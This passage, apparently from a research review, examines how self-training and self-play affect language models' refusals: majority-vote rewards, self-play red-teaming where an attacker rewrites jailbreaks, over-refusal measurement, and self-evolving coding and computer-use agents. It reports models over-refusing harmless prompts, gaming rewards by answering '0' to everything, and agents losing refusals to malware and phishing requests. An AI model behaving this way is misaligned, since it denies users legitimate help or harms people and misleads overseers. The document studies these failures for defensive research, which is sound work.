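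Adding only 50 harmless instructions raised attack success in all five models. The researchers argue that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more compliant in general. They did not train on the same instructions with random rewards, so the experiment does not show how much of the increase came from voting rather than from any training on these instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data and self-training on code can also weaken refusals.

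### Why refusals win the vote

Amplifying existing habits does not explain every result. Qwen 0.5B complied with 74% of the Llama Artifacts jailbreak prompts before training, so a majority vote between refusing and complying should usually have made it more compliant. After training on those prompts, its attack success rate was 0%.

Safety amplification was stronger than harmfulness amplification, which Khattar and colleagues attribute to how the replies end. In a mathematics problem, the program can count votes by comparing final answers. A reply to a jailbreak has no final answer, so the program used the reply's last token as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, such as "cannot comply", while harmful replies end in many different ways.

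Suppose that a model writes ten replies to a jailbreak. Four are refusals with the same last token, and six are harmful answers with six different last tokens. The refusals win by four votes to one, and every harmful answer earns nothing. A 40% tendency to refuse therefore rises, instead of falling as it did in the two-way vote. More generally, if a share $r$ of replies are refusals with one common ending, and the harmful replies divide evenly among $k$ endings, refusing wins when

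$$r > \frac{1-r}{k}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If the harmful answers split evenly among six endings, refusal wins the vote whenever the refusal rate is above about 14%. The vote can therefore favor refusing simply because refusals resemble one another, without any judgment that the request is harmful.

In preliminary experiments with a different counting rule, the researchers gave every reply without a number the same blank label. Attack success fell further, though not consistently across models and attacks. Under that rule, a refusal and a harmful answer without a number earn the same reward. The vote could still favor refusals over harmful answers with numbered steps, which may explain the fall.

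A related method also relies on refusals being uniform, but doesn't use a vote. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded replies for low entropy, meaning the model was confident about each next token. For Llama 3.1 8B, average entropy was 0.48 for safe replies to jailbreaks and 1.16 for harmful ones. Training on 15,000 unlabeled prompts raised the share of jailbreaks the model resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%. Rewarding high entropy instead lowered that share to 72.1%. In this experiment, rewarding text that was familiar to the model also rewarded its refusals, a possibility that the research on self-preference had left open.

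### Safety or stock phrases

Llama Guard 3 checks whether a reply is harmful, not whether it makes sense, so a model that gives the same meaningless reply to everything also has a low attack success rate. Some of the apparent safety could therefore come from the model collapsing into stock phrases.

Majority voting rewards a model for collapsing to a single answer, because identical replies always agree. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows this happening to Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. The model earned full reward for answering 0 after correctly calculating that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and again for answering 0 after deriving the right formula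 for a wheel's maximum speed.

Khattar and colleagues found similar replies in their own logs. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama 1B often called a mathematics question a classic problem and said the answer was 0. Llama 8B began many solutions with nearly the same words, whatever the problem. The next table compares accuracy on AMC problems with the change in attack success.

| Model | AMC before training | AMC, mathematics only | AMC, with WildJailbreak | Attack success, WildJailbreak | AMC, with Llama Artifacts | Attack success, Llama Artifacts |
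|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 13.0% | 41% → 3% | 13.3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3% | 36% → 2% | 36.0% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2% | 6% → 1% | 1.2% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 20.5% | 35% → 16% | 21.7% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 6.2% | 3% → 0% | 0.0% | 90% → 88% |

Collapse is a plausible explanation for Llama 1B's drop in accuracy to 1.2%, well below where it started. The 50 added prompts amounted to 60% of the mathematics set, so the set had about 83 problems and a score of 1.2% means one correct answer. A model that answered 0 every time could easily score that.

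Collapse is a poor explanation for why Qwen 0.5B became much safer on both sets, because the model also kept most of its gains in mathematics. It may still have learned a single stock reply to jailbreaks. Collapse does not guarantee safety either. With Llama Artifacts in the training mix, Llama 8B got every mathematics problem wrong and still complied with 88% of the jailbreaks.

The researchers tested a filter that withheld rewards unless the winning vote was a number. With this filter, Qwen 0.5B showed neither the fall in attack success on JailbreakV-28k nor the loss of accuracy. Both effects therefore seem to come from rewarding votes on the jailbreak prompts. The study also shows that an attacker who controls training prompts can make a model more harmful even with the filter.

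The study reports no test of over-refusal. Even in the runs with harmless instructions, the researchers measured only attack success and mathematics accuracy afterwards, and neither shows whether the model refuses harmless requests. Without a test such as XSTest, the fall from 41% to 3% could reflect better recognition of harmful requests or a tendency to refuse anything that resembles one.

The entropy experiment gives some reason to suspect the second possibility. Shen and colleagues report that as training continued, their model became more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions. They suggest stopping training earlier or using a stronger KL penalty, but give no over-refusal rate.

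### Whether safety has to cost accuracy

In every run that mixed jailbreaks with mathematics, the models ended up 1.5 to 14 points worse at mathematics than after training on mathematics alone. Khattar and colleagues call this a "reasoning tax". They extended the mixed runs from 250 to 350 steps to compensate for the added prompts. The models still got slightly less mathematics training, about 219 steps' worth, but that shortfall cannot explain why some ended below their starting accuracy.

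The researchers used no KL penalty in the voting experiment, whereas Shen and colleagues varied its strength in their entropy experiment. With the weakest penalty, the model resisted 99.7% of jailbreaks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a test of general reasoning. With the strongest, it resisted 93.6%. An intermediate penalty gave 99.1% resistance with no loss on BBH, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on AMC mathematics problems rose from 16.8% to 20.5%. This shows that a model can gain jailbreak resistance from its own signals without getting worse at mathematics. It doesn't prove that a penalty would have preserved accuracy in the voting experiment, because the two experiments used different rewards and training prompts.

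### When an early lead becomes permanent

He et al. prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely. The proof depends heavily on the first assumption, which rules out a change in the majority answer. Such changes were rare when they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong.

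Near an even split, luck matters more. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the chance that the runner-up overtakes the leader and wins for good. In the simplest version, it is

$$P = \Phi^{c}\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{\eta}}\right),$$

where $g$ is the logarithm of the leader's probability divided by the runner-up's, $\eta$ is the effective size of each update, and $s$ measures the noise in the votes. The function $\Phi^{c}$ gives the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the value in brackets. A larger initial lead makes an upset less likely, while larger updates make it more likely.

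For a two-way choice with eight votes per step, $s$ is about 0.49. If $\eta$ is 0.1, the median in their main setting, a request that the model initially refuses 60% of the time has less than a 1% chance of becoming one that it always answers. The chance is about 10% if the model initially refuses 55% of the time, and about 30% at 52%. Two training runs from the same model could therefore end with opposite policies for the most borderline requests.

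Once an answer is clearly ahead, it tends to keep its lead. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one answer reached 95% probability. Among 1,792 decided questions in runs that continued for 300 steps, no answer later lost its lead. The questions were multiple-choice with single-letter answers, so the result may not carry over exactly to refusals, which can be worded in many ways.

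Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same early lock-in with longer mathematical answers. They studied Llama 3.2 3B on MATH-500, a standard test. On the problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the final third. Performance declined on 53.8% of all the test problems, yet average accuracy held steady or improved slightly because the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve. An average refusal rate could similarly hide worse behavior on many individual prompts.

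Lin and colleagues propose using the flip rate, which is how often the majority answer changes from one step to the next, as a warning sign that can be measured without correct answers. It rises early in training, then falls as answers lock in, before average accuracy visibly drops. Developers could track flips between refusing and answering in the same way. However, once the flips stop, adjusting the votes may no longer change the outcome.

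### How votes on one request affect another

These calculations treat each request separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) that at practical batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a prompt comes from that prompt's own reward. The rest comes from the other prompts in the batch. A model that refuses a request 40% of the time could therefore become more likely to refuse it if the majority vote is to refuse on most prompts in the batch.

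This sharing helps in mathematics because wrong votes on different problems push the weights in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out, but mistakes that follow a common pattern do not. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the correct labels at random, the expected update kept its direction. Its similarity to the correct update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction, when they flipped the same share according to reply length.

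They did not test refusals, but refusals recur across requests, so votes for them probably add up instead of canceling out. This could explain why Qwen 0.5B stopped complying with jailbreaks it had mostly answered before. It also suggests that over-refusal could spread from jailbreaks to similar but harmless requests, even if the training data contains none of the harmless ones.

Sharing weights also makes the outcome on any one question harder to predict from its starting point. In the multiple-choice experiments, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time when 64 questions trained together, compared with 83% when questions did not share weights. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes collapse to this coupling between problems and derives a size threshold for it.

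Longer training may cause collapse even in models that look healthy at first. He and colleagues found that accuracy under majority voting rose at first, then fell while the reward kept climbing. Even with the most stable settings they could find, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They also found that small training sets can prevent collapse. However, the safety experiment used only about 130 prompts in its mixed runs, and two of its Llama models were already repeating stock phrases within 350 steps.

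## Models trained against their own attacks

The majority-vote experiments used fixed collections of jailbreak prompts, whereas in self-play safety training a model writes new prompts as training proceeds. An attacker rewrites requests to draw bad replies from a defender, the defender learns to handle them, and the attacker must then find new requests that work. One model can play both roles, or developers can train separate models side by side.

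A model can be trained through self-play without judging its own outputs. Self-RedTeam, Safety Self-Play and SEAS all use an outside model for scoring, while TriPlay-RL trains an evaluator alongside the attacker and defender.

### The rewards in Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a plain request from WildJailbreak, and the defender sees only the rewritten version. Both reason privately before they write. WildGuard-7B, which stays fixed, then decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

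The defender gains or loses one amount based on whether its reply is harmful and another based on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's total. The table shows the defender's reward when both amounts are 1.

| Defender's reply | Judge reads the prompt as harmful | Judge reads the prompt as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | +2 | 0 |
| Harmless reply that does not refuse | 0 | +2 |
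| Harmful reply | −2 | 0 |

Half of the 26,000 training requests are harmless, which stops the defender from winning by refusing everything. If every request were harmful, a defender that always refused would get the maximum score of 2 each time. With an even mix, it averages 1, compared with 2 for a defender that handles both kinds correctly.

If all the harmless requests were plain, a defender could answer those and refuse anything that looks odd. The attacker therefore rewrites half of them to look suspicious, and it wins if the defender refuses the rewritten requests. The attacker also earns a bonus when WildGuard classifies the rewritten prompt the same way as the original, which discourages it from turning a harmless request into a harmful one.

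The protection depends on WildGuard classifying the disguised prompt correctly. Suppose it sometimes misclassifies the shopkeeper's question as a thief's and also labels the answer harmful. With the rewards in the table, refusing has a higher average reward than answering once this happens more than a third of the time, the same threshold as in STAIR.

The rewards also discourage safe advice in reply to harmful requests. A defender that answered a question about burglary with tips on securing a house would earn 0, no more than it would for refusing the shopkeeper.

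### What the equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues support the design with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. A reward model gives each prompt $x$ and reply $y$ a score $r(x,y)$, which is −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The attacker $A$ tries to lower the average score and the defender $D$ tries to raise it:

$$\min_{A}\,\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

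At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender replies safely to every possible prompt at any such equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score to −1. An equilibrium attacker does at least as well, so the average at equilibrium would also be −1. But the defender could then score at least 0 by refusing everything, so this was not an equilibrium.

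The argument works only if a refusal never scores below zero. Liu and colleagues assume that it scores zero because it is safe but unhelpful. If refusing a harmless prompt scored −1, the same as a harmful answer, the attacker could send harmless prompts and a model that always refused would score −1, so there would be no contradiction.

Because of the same assumption, the theorem does not rule out over-refusal, and a useless model that refuses everything can satisfy it. Suppose no safe reply to a particular harmful prompt scores above 0. If the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium.

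In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restrict the defender to strategies that do not refuse harmless requests, and state that the theorem still applies as written. But in the proof, the defender falls back on refusing every request, which the restriction forbids. A repaired proof would need a defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers harmless ones, which is the skill that training is supposed to teach.

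The theorem is also limited because it defines "safe" as safe according to the reward model. An equilibrium defender could give harmful replies as long as the reward model scored them as safe. This is a practical concern because Feng and colleagues found that refusal wording can mislead WildGuard-7B.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They trained for 200 steps, and their safest Qwen model still gave harmful replies to 37% of WildJailbreak's harmful jailbreak prompts.

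### Results on harmful and harmless prompts

Liu and colleagues tested five models on 14 benchmarks. Eleven of the benchmarks use fixed prompts, and the other three use an attack method that adapts to the model. Four of the models had already been through ordinary safety training. The fifth was an abliterated Llama, meaning that its refusals had been suppressed.

To separate the effect of the attacker from that of the rewards, they also trained each model only as a defender, on fixed prompts. Both versions included some supervised training on ordinary chat replies that the starting model had written, to maintain conversation quality. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's jailbreak prompts and on its disguised harmless ones.

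| Model | Attack success: before | Fixed prompts | Self-play | Over-refusal: before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 1.6% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, abliterated | 99.1% | 43.2% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 10.6% | 19.4% |

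Self-play reduced attack success more than fixed prompts did in all five models, but it also led to more refusals of disguised harmless prompts. For the Qwen models, the increase over the starting point was only three to six prompts out of 210, so its consistent direction matters more than its size. One plausible reason for the increase is that the attacker keeps producing harmful prompts that look harmless, which trains the defender to refuse borderline prompts.

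On XSTest, by contrast, the four ordinary models refused slightly fewer harmless questions after self-play (Llama 3.1 8B went from 7.6% to 5.1%), while the abliterated model went from 1.2% to 8.0%. A reader who saw only these results would conclude that self-play had reduced over-refusal in most of the models.

The gap between the tests became very large when Liu and colleagues removed the private reasoning step and the chat training. Llama 3.1 8B then complied with only 2.4% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, but it refused 47.2% of the disguised harmless ones, compared with 1.5% on XSTest. The model had apparently learned to refuse anything written like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for, and XSTest's short, plain questions don't resemble jailbreaks.

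Restoring the reasoning step cut refusals of disguised harmless prompts to 14.8%, while attack success rose to 14.0%. Adding the chat data cut those refusals further, to 6.4%, while attack success rose to 21.4%. In the abliterated model, however, the chat data raised over-refusal from 8.2% to 19.4%.

WildGuard both supplied the training labels and scored much of the evaluation. As a check, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen3Guard as the judge but still evaluated it with WildGuard. Attack success on WildJailbreak was slightly lower, at 44.1%, so the improvement does not come only from quirks of WildGuard. But refusal wording can mislead Qwen3Guard too, and this check would not reveal a weakness that both guards share.

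GPT-4o, which took no part in training, judged whether attacks from one of the adaptive methods succeeded. With this judge, the measured success rate against Qwen2.5 14B fell only from 76% to 66%. These attacks run over several turns of conversation, while the training used single prompts, so the smaller improvement may be due more to the attacks than to the judge.

### An evaluator that trains with the defender

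*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed evaluator cannot stay reliable over long safety training, because judgments of harm depend on context. The system has an attacker, a defender and an evaluator, which start from the same Qwen3 model but have separate weights. Each round uses GRPO to update the attacker, then the defender, then the evaluator.

The evaluator begins as a copy of the defender, so this counts as self-judged training, but it trains on labels from other models. Several safety models vote on whether each reply is safe, and further models then separate plain refusals from helpful replies. Because the labels cover replies from the current round, the evaluator continues to train on the defender's latest behavior, which addresses the "stale" reward model problem that Lee and colleagues described.

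The defender earns −1 for a harmful reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. Under GRPO, whether a refusal becomes more or less likely depends on the other replies in its group. If three of four replies are refusals and the fourth is harmful, each refusal gets a normalized score of +0.58 and becomes more likely. If the fourth is instead safe and helpful, each refusal gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. Training can therefore move the defender from harmful replies to refusals at first, then discourage refusals once it starts producing safe and helpful replies.

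Safety training systems differ in how they rank a refusal against a safe alternative when the request is harmful. The rewards below are on each system's own scale, with Self-RedTeam's two amounts again set to 1.

| System | Plain refusal | Safe, helpful alternative | Full harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| TriPlay-RL | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Safety Self-Play | 1 | 1 | 0 |

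Over ten iterations, attack success against Qwen3-14B fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024, two collections of harmful prompts. Attack success also fell overall for the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, although it rose in some iterations.

Tan and colleagues did not test over-refusal. Every starting prompt was harmful (200 requests from HarmBench, each in nine forms), so the defender never trained on a harmless one. They found little change in instruction following, science, mathematics and coding, but tests of these skills contain few questions that resemble harmful requests. Under this reward, a model that learns to redirect harmful requests toward safe topics might also redirect harmless ones. If a shopkeeper asked how people shoplift, it might recommend a security firm and name no methods, which a test that counts refusals could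 miss.

The 14-billion-parameter evaluator's accuracy at sorting replies into the three classes rose from 97.0% to 98.2%. The smaller evaluators reached only 64.3% (8B) and 56.2% (4B). These figures probably overstate all three models' accuracy, because the test set kept only replies on which two automated labeling methods agreed, which removes many of the hard cases.

Surprisingly, the smallest defender became safer even though its evaluator was wrong so often. The paper doesn't break down the errors, but perhaps the evaluator mostly confused refusals with helpful replies and still recognized harm. If so, attack success would fall as intended while the reward for being helpful rather than refusing became mostly noise. Tan and colleagues warn that evaluator errors may grow over iterations in a closed loop.

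### Training only on harmful goals

Safety Self-Play, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also uses one model as attacker and defender. An outside language model scores each reply from 1 to 5 according to written rules on prohibited uses. A score of 1 means a refusal or a safe redirection, and 5 means full compliance with a harmful request. For a score $s$, the rewards are

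$$r_{\text{defender}} = \frac{5-s}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{s-1}{4},$$

which always add up to 1.

All 5,000 training goals are harmful, and a refusal always earns the defender the full reward, so nothing in the game itself stops it from refusing everything.

A memory of past failures makes the training more one-sided. The system stores prompts on which the defender earned less than half the maximum reward and replays them, prioritizing those with the lowest rewards and those it has replayed least. It removes a prompt once the defender handles it well. Unnecessary refusals never add a prompt to this memory, because the judge gives every refusal a perfect score.

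Over three iterations, the success rates of six attack methods against Qwen2.5-7B fell from between 38.6% and 94.5% to between 1.3% and 3.0%. Wang and colleagues measured these rates with the same five-point scoring scheme they used to train the model, counting a score of 3 or more as a successful attack. The low rates therefore measure how well the model learned to satisfy that scheme, and a judge with different standards might find more harm.

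The trained models refused about 25% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, compared with 28% to 36% for the same models with four other defenses. But the comparison leaves out the models before training, so it cannot show whether self-play raised or lowered over-refusal. General ability fell somewhat. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 79.5% to 72.6%, whereas Self-RedTeam left the same model's score almost unchanged.

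Wang and colleagues report the rewards during training but not attack success after each iteration. Without the memory, the two rewards mirrored each other around 0.5 and neither side pulled ahead. With the memory, both tended to rise. Both averages can rise, even though the rewards in each exchange add up to 1, because the memory replays each side's failures separately and the averages no longer cover the same exchanges. The rising curves suggest that each side was fixing old failures, but they do not measure how safe the defender had become against new attacks.

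### One model or two

Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play use one set of weights for both attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against this in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They say that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that training one set of weights for opposite goals can produce degenerate results, such as an attacker that refuses to attack. They had reason to worry about refusals, because the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B would not write attacks and they had to use an abliterated copy.

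Wang and colleagues found the opposite when they tried both arrangements. With separate models, attack success against Qwen2.5-7B was 4.9% to 7.1%, compared with 1.3% to 3.0% for the shared model. However, their experiment tested only harm, and attack success would also fall if sharing weights made the model quicker to refuse.

Paulus and colleagues also object to making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's. The attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which neither answers the request usefully nor declines it well. In their system, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns its reward when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful.

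AdvGame's judge compares two replies instead of scoring one. It chooses the more compliant reply if the request is harmless, and the reply that better steers the user toward safe, related information if the request is harmful. As in STAR-S, the dataset's label, not the judge, determines whether a request is harmful. The label is reliable only if the attacker has kept the request's original meaning, so a separate check discards the comparison if the meaning has changed.

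### SEAS round by round

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker and defender for three rounds, both starting from Llama 3 8B. For the defender, they chose the version without safety training so that their method's effect would be easier to see, and they first taught it to follow ordinary instructions.

In each round, the attacker writes prompts and the defender answers each one five times. Llama Guard 2, which stays fixed, labels every reply safe or unsafe. DPO then trains the defender to prefer a safe reply over an unsafe one to the same prompt, and trains the attacker to prefer prompts that worked. The paper doesn't describe a second classifier for measuring attack success, so Llama Guard 2 probably labeled the replies for both training and evaluation.

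On the project's own test prompts, attack success fell from 62.2% to 21.4%, 11.0% and then 7.0% over three rounds of training. Training in repeated rounds helped, as it did in STAIR. When Diao and colleagues instead trained the original defender once on the data from all three rounds, attack success fell only to 26.8%.

The latest attacker's success followed a very different course. Diao and colleagues tested every version of the attacker against every version of the defender.

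| Attacker | Defender at start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At start | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

After three rounds, the defender was safer against every attacker than at the start, but it improved less, and less steadily, against the later attackers. The last attacker's success rate rose slightly after the first round and was still 74.0% at the end. When each version of the defender faced the attacker from its own round, it was no safer at the end than at the start (attack success was 54.9%, 59.0%, 51.5% and 74.0%). A falling attack success rate on a fixed benchmark therefore does not show that a model has become hard to attack, because the model may only have learned to resist the kinds of attack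 in the benchmark.

Over-refusal did not increase. GPT-4 classified the defender's replies to XSTest, and over the three rounds the defender refused harmless questions at about the same rate while refusing unsafe ones more often. Diao and colleagues also wrote 300 harmless prompts that imitate the aggressive style of attacks, and the defender refused fewer of these each round. This result is stronger than the one on XSTest because prompts of this kind exposed the problem in Self-RedTeam.

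SEAS updates the reference model every round, so the penalty for moving away from it did not limit total drift. Two other features of the training may explain the result. Llama Guard 2 labels both refusals and harmless answers as safe, so the pairs of safe and unsafe replies never teach the model to prefer refusing over a harmless answer. Diao and colleagues also mixed 2,000 safety pairs per round with 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each later round, so ordinary conversation made up 78% of the pairs in the first round and 88% in the others.

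### What keeps refusals from spreading

The four systems rely on different protections against over-refusal, and only two of them have results from before and after training.

| System | Who scores the defender | Harmless material in training | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | WildGuard, fixed | Half of the prompts, many of them disguised, plus chat data | Up on disguised prompts, slightly down on XSTest for four of five models |
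| TriPlay-RL | An evaluator retrained each round on other models' votes | None | Not tested |
| Safety Self-Play | An outside language model | None | About 25% on OR-Bench, with no starting figure |
| SEAS | Llama Guard 2, fixed | General conversation pairs | Stable on XSTest, down on aggressive-looking prompts |

Training on disguised harmless prompts is the most direct protection against over-refusal, since it penalizes the same mistake that over-refusal tests measure. Yet Self-RedTeam's models trained on such prompts and still became more likely to refuse them, while SEAS's models trained without them and became less likely to. The comparison is slightly unfair to Self-RedTeam, because most of its models refused almost none of the disguised prompts in its test to begin with, which left little room to improve, and because they faced a different attacker. Still, it suggests that the balance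 between safety training and ordinary conversation can matter as much as the design of the reward.

TriPlay-RL favors helpful safe replies only when the prompt is harmful. This should make refusals less blunt, but whether it also prevents refusals of harmless questions depends on how the habit generalizes. When agents are trained, the defender's original task can help discourage needless refusals. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026), which ran self-play at the scale of a production model, rewarded defenders for both resisting an attack and completing their original task.

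A cooperative version of the game produced the largest measured drop in over-refusal. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to answer and another to give it feedback when a reply seemed unsafe or needlessly cautious. The answering model received a reward only if an outside judge found its reply safe and not an over-refusal. The feedback model received more reward when its advice turned a bad reply into a good one, and lost reward when it did the opposite.

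Unsafe replies on WildJailbreak fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Both models stay in use after training, so these figures measure the pair working together, not a single model. Some of the improvement came before any training, from letting one model comment on the other's replies. When the researchers replaced the detailed comments with a stock sentence stating the correct label, the system did worse than the trained pair, especially at turning unnecessary refusals into answers.

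## Self-training on code and tasks, with no score for safety

Many self-training systems reward only success at a task, such as predicting a program's output, and never show the model a harmful request. Because no judge scores refusals in this training, a judge's bias cannot explain any drop in refusals. These systems are therefore a useful comparison for self-judged safety training.

### A model that writes its own exercises

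In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a pretrained model proposes coding problems and learns by solving them. For each problem, it has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples and a short description.

The model looks at a few earlier problems and writes a new one. A Python interpreter runs each problem's program to check that it works and gives the same output every time, and also checks the model's solutions. The model earns a reward for correct answers and another for proposing problems it can learn from. The algorithm's "safety" check tests whether a program is safe to run, not how the model replies to people.

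### Safety before and after

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has unintended and harmful results. The paper compares four published Absolute Zero models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. For the first three tests, the table shows the share of harmful prompts that received a safe reply. For the last, RedCode-Gen, it shows the share of malware requests that the model refused.

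| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

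All 14 figures fell. The smallest drop on HarmBench was 18 of 400 replies, which could be chance, but SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 prompts, so chance cannot explain the drops there. The 7-billion-parameter Coder model went from refusing 50 of 160 malware requests to refusing one.

A falling safe rate can mean that a model has become better at harmful tasks, not just more willing to attempt them, because a failed attempt may count as safe. Absolute Zero made the models more capable, for example raising the smaller Coder model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.0% to 72.6%. Refusals of malware requests are better evidence of willingness, since a model can refuse whether or not it could have written the code.

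To follow the change over time, Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves on the two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them on HarmBench every 10 steps. The safe rate trended downward, which suggests that safety eroded gradually.

The problems and solutions that the model wrote were all ordinary coding material, so harmful training data did not cause the drop in safety. When the researchers fine-tuned the original Coder model on the correct solutions instead of using reinforcement learning, its HarmBench safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.3%. After Absolute Zero, it was 63.5%. They suggest that optimization pressure is a main cause. The comparison shows that the training method matters, but the two methods may also have changed the weights by different amounts.

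DPO on 1,000 pairs of safety examples raised the Qwen2.5 7B version's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.8%, still below the original 64.0%. The gain is only 13 more safe replies across 400 prompts.

### Models with more safety training

Absolute Zero starts from base models, which have had little safety training. Before self-training, these four models already gave unsafe replies to 18% to 45% of the prompts, depending on the model and test. The results therefore show a decline in an already weak tendency toward safety, rather than the loss of well-trained refusals.

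Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tested the stronger case in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* by applying Absolute Zero and another self-training method, EVOL-RL, to instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 4B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. At first, these models refused 96–99% of harmful requests from AdvBench. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and were around 70–75% after 500. Self-training can therefore erode trained refusals too, at least in small models. These rates do not show how many of the lost refusals became harmful answers rather than safe advice.

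### A computer-use agent that stopped refusing

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates desktop software and learns from tasks that a second model makes harder as the agent improves. SEAgent completed an unsafe action in 55.3% of 140 risky cases from the RiOSWorld benchmark, up from 39.5%. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell in cases involving CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to block bots.

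Some of the increase probably comes from greater skill. Self-training also raised the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks in the code editor VS Code from 13.0% to 40.5%, and an agent that finishes more tasks will finish more unsafe ones. But in most risk categories, GPT-4o also judged that the agent more often intended unsafe actions, whether or not it completed them.

In one example, a user wants to insert a horrific picture into a normal video, with a caption meant to startle viewers on social media. The original agent refused, but after self-training it opened an image editor and started the task. Shao and colleagues consider the request clearly unethical, but it could also be for an ordinary horror prank. If so, the original agent was over-refusing. Their study did not measure over-refusal, so it cannot show whether self-training reduced it too.

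### When only the memory changes

An agent can also change its behavior without any training, by keeping notes on past tasks and reading them before new ones. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, kept such notes over three rounds of work on 50 software problems. With the notes in the prompt, its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, refused 54.4% of RedCode-Gen's malware requests, down from 99.4%. Attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the model's weights never changed, these figures don't measure how self-training affects weights, and removing the notes would undo the effect.

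The new prompt also told the model to use its past strategies to help complete the task, which may have discouraged refusals. When Shao and colleagues told it to treat the notes only as a reference, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

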